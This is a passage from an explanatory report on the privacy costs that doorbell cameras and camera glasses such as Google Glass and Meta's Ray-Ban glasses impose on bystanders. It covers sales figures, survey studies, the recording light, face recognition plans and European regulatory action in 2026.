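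Search Party's results are modest too. Ring's advertisement claimed more than one reunited dog a day. Engadget's success rate of around 0.005 percent is probably unfair, because it seems to count all of a country's lost dogs (365 a year is 0.005 percent of 7.3 million), and most of their owners never started a search. The share of searches that find the dog would be a better measure.

### What visitors and neighbours give up

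When a purchase harms people who had no part in it, economists call the harm a negative externality. The buyer of a doorbell camera compares its price with its benefits and has little reason to count the harm to a neighbour whose comings and goings it records. Makers will therefore design doorbells mainly for the buyer. This is why Ring can describe Familiar Faces as private when the faceprints stay in the owner's account, even though the people they identify may not know they are stored there.

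Doorbell cameras affect some people more than others. If 18 percent of the homes on a delivery driver's route had one, a driver with 150 stops a day would encounter about 27 cameras daily and could refuse only by finding another job.

Neighbours can also benefit from a doorbell camera that records them. It may capture the person who broke into their car, and Search Party may find a dog for someone who owns no camera. These benefits to non-owners are the best argument that doorbell cameras could come to be accepted as phones were. But if a camera only diverts a burglar to the house next door, it harms the neighbour it records.

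Mutual ownership may do less for trust in home cameras than it did for trust in phones. Two neighbours with doorbell cameras can record each other, but a tenant whose landlord controls the camera, or a cleaner who works in other people's houses, records nobody in return.

The law can make owners take some of these harms into account. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford, England, ruled that a man's home cameras had broken data protection law and amounted to harassment of his neighbour, Mary Fairhurst, who had moved out of her home by then. The man had installed the cameras after thieves tried to steal his car. The judge particularly criticised the microphones, which could pick up conversations well beyond his property. The judge accepted that protecting a home was a legitimate reason to have a camera, but thought he could have done it without recording his neighbours' speech.

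## Camera glasses: Google Glass and Meta's glasses

Google sold its camera glasses, Glass, from 2013 to 2015 and then gave up on the consumer market. Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear company that owns Ray-Ban, sold more than 7 million pairs of theirs in 2025. Both products made people fear that strangers would film them without their knowledge. Meta's glasses look like ordinary sunglasses, which helped them sell but makes them hard for bystanders to recognise. In 2026 that led to lawsuits, a new safeguard and attempts to stop sales in Europe.

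### Why Google Glass failed

Glass was a thin metal frame with a camera and a tiny screen above the right eye. According to FutureFive New Zealand (2015), Google first sold it to selected "Explorers" in the United States in April 2013 for $1,500. The public could buy it at the same price from May 2014 until 19 January 2015. The Los Angeles Times article *Google to end explorer program for Glass, realign wearable business* (2015) reported that Glass would leave Google's research lab and that its head would report to Tony Fadell. Google later made a version for businesses, which it discontinued in 2023.

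Some businesses banned Glass before the public could buy it. According to Skift's *Caesars the first casino to ban Google Glass, will others follow?* (2013), the 5 Point Cafe in Seattle was apparently the first, and Caesars told guests not to wear it while gambling or watching shows. The owner of the 5 Point, a bar, also banned it from his restaurant. His business partner explained in ABA Journal's *Restaurant ejects diner who insisted on wearing Google Glass* that people who see someone take out a camera can step aside, but they get no such chance with Glass. Mangalindan (2014) reported in *Movie theaters* that American cinemas adopted a rule against wearable recording devices in October 2014, mainly because they feared film piracy.

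In *Did Google Glass Wearers Actually Get Punched in the Face?*, Novak (2026) could not find a single case of a wearer being punched, although people remember it happening. In the two incidents that made national news, both in San Francisco in 2014, someone pulled the glasses off the wearer's face. Novak also notes that Glass caused eye strain and had a very short battery life.

Privacy officials also had concerns about Glass, and more than thirty of them asked Google for answers, according to EPIC's *Google Glass and Privacy*. In 2013 Google said it would not approve face recognition apps for Glass.

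ITIF blames Glass's failure partly on privacy panic, citing a 2014 survey by the research firm Toluna in which seven in ten consumers refused it over privacy. That is probably a misreading of the survey. Price (2014), in *Study*, repeated Adweek's claim that privacy and safety concerns would stop 72 percent of Americans from wearing Glass. But PhoneArena's *Privacy issues lead 72% in U.S. to reject Google Glass* reports that 72 percent would not buy it, with privacy and safety as the main reasons. B&T's *Google Glass* (2014), which carries Toluna's Australian announcement, reports that 28 percent of Americans would consider buying one. The two figures add up to 100, so the 72 percent apparently includes everyone who would not consider buying Glass, even people who only thought it too expensive.

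Some of the Australian respondents would consider buying Glass despite their privacy concerns. Seventy-one percent had such concerns and 41 percent would consider paying A$1,670, so at least 12 percent must have been in both groups.

TweakTown's *only 1 out of 10 Americans would wear Google Glass* describes a survey of 1,000 American adults in which 45 percent would not wear Glass because of its looks or because they expected it to be irritating. IoT Now reports that 68 percent of 1,132 people in a British survey were unlikely to buy it because they would be too embarrassed to wear it in public. That embarrassment may be partly about privacy, since people don't like wearing something that makes others uneasy. In Rasmussen Reports' *85% Express Major Privacy Concerns About Google Glass*, 85 percent of American adults thought such devices were likely to violate other people's privacy.

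But a product can succeed even if most people refuse it. Forrester estimated that 12 percent of American internet users, or 21.6 million people, would wear a device like Glass from a brand they trusted. That is about three times the number of pairs of glasses Meta sold worldwide in 2025. One Forrester analyst predicted that Glass would be "the next iPhone". Google reached few of those 21.6 million people, and the more likely reasons are Glass's price and limited usefulness. Privacy concerns probably did more to make Glass unpleasant to wear than to keep people from wanting it.

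### Why Meta's glasses sold

Meta's first glasses, Ray-Ban Stories, came out in 2021 for $299. In 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had sold about 300,000 pairs and that owners were actively using fewer than a tenth of them. A low price and a familiar frame were not enough to make them popular. The next version, Ray-Ban Meta, came out in October 2023 at the same price, with better sound and a better camera. It later gained an AI assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at.

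| | Google Glass | Ray-Ban Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Launch price | $1,500 | $299 |
| Appearance | Metal band with a visible screen | Classic Ray-Ban frame |
| Main uses | Notifications, directions, pictures | Music, calls, pictures, AI assistant |
| Sign that it is recording | Glow from the wearer's screen | White light on the frame |
| Where people bought it | From Google, at first by invitation | Opticians and other shops |

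EssilorLuxottica said it sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, compared with about 2 million in 2023 and 2024 together. The Next Web's *Seven million cameras on seven million faces* (2026) gives 7 million as the total ever sold, which understates the growth. It also cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that Meta had about 82 percent of the world market in the second half of 2025.

Growth then slowed. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) reports that EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue rose 20 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates. This revenue includes sales of Nuance Audio, glasses that help people hear, so it is not an exact measure of Meta's glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Counterpoint estimate that worldwide shipments of smart glasses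 without displays rose 139 percent in the second half of 2025. Revenue and shipments are different measures, but the drop in growth is still large.

The whole company's revenue rose 7.2 percent on the same basis, to 7.49 billion euros (EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026)). Ordinary eyewear drove the growth, while sales of Meta's glasses slowed, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report. EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved in a year, partly because investors worried about the glasses' privacy problems and sales prospects.

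The timing of the slowdown, after a summer of bad publicity, is only weak evidence that distrust caused it. Growth rates usually fall as sales get larger, and some buyers may have been waiting for Google's new glasses. The forecasting firm IDC expects annual shipments of glasses without displays to double between 2026 and 2030, or grow about 19 percent a year, and third-quarter growth was close to that rate.

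Sales also don't show how many owners still wear their glasses, since the 7 million includes anyone who bought a pair in 2025 and has stopped wearing it. In July, Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that online criticism was affecting whether owners wore their glasses.

### The workers in Kenya

Early in 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported on workers at Sama, a company in Nairobi that prepared AI training data for Meta. The workers said they had to review footage from Meta's glasses that showed people having sex, using the toilet, undressing and handling financial documents.

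Customers in the United States sued Meta on 4 March, arguing that it had advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" while sending footage to human reviewers. People who said the glasses had recorded them without their knowledge brought a second suit. Privacy regulators in Britain and Kenya opened investigations. In April Meta ended its contract with Sama, saying that Sama did not meet its standards, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice.

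Meta answered that its terms of service tell users about human review. *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that pictures and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, but contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI. Meta filters this material to remove identifying information. If the workers' accounts are accurate, reviewers still saw intimate scenes despite the filter.

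Amazon, Google and Apple had gone through much the same scandal over smart speakers in 2019, so Meta could have predicted how people would react. The glasses add a problem, because the wearer's acceptance of the terms of service does not cover other people in the footage, such as a partner walking out of the bathroom.

### The plan for face recognition

In February 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its glasses, a feature called "Name Tag" inside the company. A wearer could look at someone and get information about them from the AI assistant. Meta was considering whether to limit this to people the wearer was already connected to on its services, or to include strangers with public accounts. An internal document from 2025 suggested launching during political turmoil, when the groups likely to object would be busy with other things. Meta replied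 that it was still considering its options and would be thoughtful before releasing anything.

In April a coalition of more than 70 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and EPIC, asked Meta to abandon the plan. They argued that neither an opt-out nor a better design could fix the feature, because a person in the street has no real way to consent to a stranger identifying them. They were particularly worried about stalkers and abusive partners using it.

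In 2024 two Harvard students had already connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face search engine and other online databases, and found the names and even home addresses of strangers within a minute or two. Meta had no part in the project, and the students pointed out that a phone camera would work too. If Meta built face recognition into the glasses, wearers would no longer need any technical skill to identify strangers this way.

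Meta's past handling of facial data is also relevant to trust in its glasses. The company shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted more than a billion faceprints. It later paid Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that it had collected faceprints without consent.

### Men who film women

The Next Web reported that a man in sunglasses approached a woman shopping in London, asked her name and called her gorgeous. She later discovered that he had filmed her with Meta's glasses and that the video had tens of thousands of views. He wanted money to delete it, calling removal "a paid service". *Researchers Show How Meta's 'Pervert Glasses' Are Used to Harass Women* (Cole, 2026) describes a study of influencers who make such videos. In August, another woman told her story in CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*.

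Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesman, told the BBC that the company has teams working against misuse but that "the onus is ultimately on individual people" not to exploit the technology. This is much the same as Andrew Bosworth's call for "social learning". Meta does, however, control the light, the camera's shape and Instagram, one of the places where people post the videos.

Nobody knows what share of wearers film strangers in this way, and it could be tiny, but some people are worried enough to pay for a warning. A $3 app that looks for the Bluetooth signals of nearby smart glasses reached third place among paid iPhone apps. Pero (2026), in *The Viral Smart Glasses-Sniffing App Is Informative, but Anticlimactic*, tested the app and found that it worked at least some of the time.

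The bad reputation also affects people who need the glasses. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, wrote to The Guardian that most of his customers for the glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty (SmarterArticles, *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm*, 2026). One, who can barely read, uses them to hear labels and letters read aloud. His patients now worry that strangers will assume the worst of them. One shop's customers are not typical of 7 million buyers, but they are a good reason not to treat every wearer as a voyeur.

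### The recording light

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a small white light on the frame that comes on when the camera records. When Ray-Ban Stories appeared in 2021, privacy regulators in Ireland and Italy questioned whether anyone would notice it. Meta enlarged the light for the 2023 model and stopped the camera from recording if something covered it. Owners found ways around this, and in 2025 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for $60.

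In July 2026 Meta announced that the camera on its second-generation glasses would also shut off if they detected that someone had tampered with or destroyed the light. Meta said it was removing Facebook Marketplace listings that offered to disable the light, and might ban or sue the people behind such services. In September TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* found that new software had also closed a loophole that let people cover the light. It also reported that a German regulator considered the light hard to see outdoors.

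The update came only weeks after Bosworth talked about social learning. As with Recall and the smart speakers, the maker changed the product after complaints, which fits Tim Henwood's account of how alarm helps reduce harm.

Meta rejected the further step of adding a shutter sound loud enough for bystanders to hear, calling it impractical. Japanese phone companies agreed on a similar measure for camera phones. The sound might annoy wearers and people nearby, but the annoyance would also make it hard to ignore.

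The same week, the Financial Times reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record sound continuously and take a picture every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask the AI what they had seen or heard. Executives had discussed leaving the light off while the feature ran. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings, and the plans could still change. Meta would not comment on prototypes but said the glasses "need to be loved by both people wearing them and those around them".

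### Whether people notice the light

A recording light protects bystanders only if they see it and know what it means. In a 2015 experiment, Rebecca Portnoff and her colleagues turned on a laptop's webcam light while people worked on assigned tasks. Forty-five percent of people working on the computer noticed the light, but only 5 percent of those working on paper did.

The German group HateAid found that 61 percent of adults did not recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal, and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). HateAid campaigns against the glasses, so it had an interest in the result.

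The light informs bystanders only if they both notice it and understand it. If 45 percent noticed it and 39 percent of those understood it, about 18 percent would know that the camera was recording (0.45 × 0.39). This is only an illustration, because a light on a stranger's face differs from one on a laptop. Still, a safeguard against tampering could work perfectly and leave most bystanders unaware of the recording.

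### What wearers and bystanders want

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 232 wearers and 293 bystanders in China. All participants first learned what the glasses do and what their light means. They then read descriptions of six situations, such as filming a trip with friends in the street or a workout among strangers in a gym, and rated them on seven-point scales.

Wearers rated recording as reasonable in every situation, from 5.92 out of 7 in the street to 4.17 in the gym. Bystanders were more concerned than wearers, averaging 5.07 against 4.59, a modest difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The two groups agreed more than the paper's title suggests about the information and protection that bystanders should get. Their answers differed significantly overall on only two of the ten items. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing and more requests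 for consent than wearers were willing to provide. The differences were widest in the gym.

Only 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers considered the light sufficient. When asked what other signals they would like, just 6 percent of bystanders and 19 percent of wearers said the light alone was enough. Most people in both groups wanted a sound.

The most important result for the smartphone analogy is that wearers who knew the glasses better were less concerned, while bystanders were about equally concerned however familiar they were with them. This suggests that familiarity reassures people who benefit from the camera but does little to reassure those it might record. But the survey took place at one point in time, so perhaps people who were less worried to begin with were more likely to try the glasses.

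The study has other limitations. Fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had ever used such glasses, because the group included people who were only interested in them. The bystanders came from university mailing lists. Depending on the situation, 65 to 90 percent of respondents said they would take some defensive action, but many would probably do less in practice, as with chatbot users who worry about their data.

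In 2014, during the Google Glass era, Tamara Denning and her colleagues sat in cafés wearing a mock-up of augmented reality glasses and then interviewed 31 bystanders. Most were indifferent or negative. Those who thought the glasses differed from other cameras mentioned how subtle they were, how easily they could record and how unusual they were. The glasses would stop being unusual as more people bought them, but they would still be subtle and record easily.

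*In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), by Divyanshu Bhardwaj and colleagues, examined the wearer's perspective. Fifteen people, some new to camera glasses, kept a diary for two weeks and then gave interviews. They thought that the recording light was ineffective and that the design made it hard for others to notice a recording. A study this small can identify such problems but not show how common they are. According to Wang and colleagues, many wearers did think about bystanders but found it hard to protect them in practice. At a busy party, for example, a wearer cannot ask everyone for permission.

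Wang and colleagues also asked ten pairs of researchers and experienced users to assess twelve possible protections. Each kind had a cost:

- Lights and sounds inform bystanders but interrupt conversations.
- Gestures or badges that refuse recording make bystanders do the work of protecting themselves.
- Automatic blurring takes control away from the wearer.
- Systems that trace a video back to its maker require people to identify themselves.

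In *Meta glasses' privacy protections neglect those being watched*, Janusz Swierczynski of Oxford argues that Meta treats privacy as the wearer's control over their own data, when it should mean an appropriate flow of information, as in Helen Nissenbaum's theory. In his research, people's norms about sharing video depended partly on whether they owned a similar device. That supports the idea that mutual ownership helped people accept phones, but most people do not own camera glasses.

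*Meta Ray Ban Smart Glasses* compares national surveys of 1,290 Norwegians in 2020 and 1,086 in 2026. Attitudes to AI in general became more positive, especially among younger people, whereas young Americans have become more concerned. A majority of Norwegians still worried about AI's effects on society, including companies abusing data. People who worried about such abuse, or about fake news and propaganda, were more likely to want technology that would warn them when smart glasses nearby were recording. The link with fake news suggests that this wish partly reflects a general distrust of technology companies. The surveys support the smartphone analogy for AI as a whole, but they do not show that people have grown more comfortable with camera glasses.

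### Where the comparison with phones holds

Camera phones and camera glasses can both film strangers, and United States law mostly treats them alike. The worst uses predate camera glasses. Men used Kodaks and phones to photograph women without consent, and people can still film secretly by holding a phone at waist height. Most wearers, like most phone owners, presumably do nothing worse than take holiday pictures. Today's glasses are also less intrusive than many people fear, because the microphone listens for a wake word but the camera starts only when the wearer presses a button or gives a command.

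The comparison is weaker on how people learn that they are on camera, and it would become weaker still if Meta sold the prototype:

| | Camera phone | Meta's current glasses | Reported prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| How recording starts | Owner takes out the phone and aims it | Wearer presses a button or speaks | Runs continuously |
| What bystanders can see | The raised phone | A small blinking light | Possibly nothing |
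| How long the camera faces people | While the owner is filming | Whenever the wearer looks at them | Whenever the wearer looks at them |

People recognise a raised phone as a sign that they may be on camera, even if they have never heard of that particular phone, and nobody had to design that signal. Bystanders have to learn what the light on a pair of glasses means, and it may mean something else on another brand.

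A phone also spends much of the day in a pocket. Someone who wears Meta's glasses with prescription lenses needs them to see, so they may keep them on in a changing room or a doctor's office. To put the camera away, they would have to go without their glasses or carry a second pair.

Face recognition would widen the difference between phones and glasses. A stranger with a phone can photograph someone and then search for the face, but glasses that did both would let the wearer learn a name during a conversation. In terms of contextual integrity, people in the street expect strangers to see their faces but not to learn who they are. Their familiarity with camera phones is no reason to think they would accept being identified.

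### Bans, lawsuits and rivals in late 2026

The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, sets out who is responsible for a recording. Wearers who share a video only with family or friends are generally exempt from EU data protection law, but those who post it on a public account have legal duties to the people in it. The maker has its own duties whenever it decides how to use the data, and should not rely on wearers to fulfil them. On informing bystanders, at least, this conflicts with Meta's view that the onus is ultimately on individual people. The statement is not binding. It also recognises that the glasses can help disabled people, for example by describing hazards.

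The board's chair, Anu Talus, wants makers to use bright lights, sounds or other warnings that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date" (EDPB).

Soares describes several attempts to restrict the glasses:

- In Germany, HateAid filed a criminal complaint in August against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers, and wants to stop sales of one model. Consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban on 24 November because it had not told buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law.
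- Hamburg's parliament called in September for a ban on public transport and in swimming pools.
- The eyewear chain Hans Anders stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium in October.
- The Dutch privacy regulator examined six models and advised consumers in November not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. It urged venues to ban them through house rules.
- Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop the company training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. They expect a ruling by 24 December.

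German law already prohibits some transmitting devices disguised as everyday objects. In 2017 the country's telecoms regulator used an earlier version of that law against a talking doll with a hidden microphone. A sales ban on the glasses would stop covert filming with them, but it would also take a reading aid away from Brassington's customers. House rules are more limited. A swimming pool can ban the glasses but make an exception for someone who needs them to find the exit.

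EU governments are backing changes to data protection law that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. The European Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to such training, but the governments want to remove it. Without that right, a bystander recorded by camera glasses would have to find out about the recording and justify an objection, and the company might still use the recording for training.

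US Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in October, calling Meta's glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They gave Meta until 25 November to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

Other companies are entering the market despite these disputes. Google plans to launch glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026, eleven years after it stopped selling Glass to consumers. The first models will have cameras and microphones but no display. Google's partners include Samsung and the eyewear brands Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Apple was expected to release glasses in early 2027, according to reports in May, and Snap was preparing a consumer version of its Specs. In China, Xiaomi and Rokid already sell their own.

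With so many makers, bystanders may have to learn a different recording signal for each brand. The EDPB encourages the industry to agree on standards, as phone companies in Japan and South Korea did for the shutter sound.
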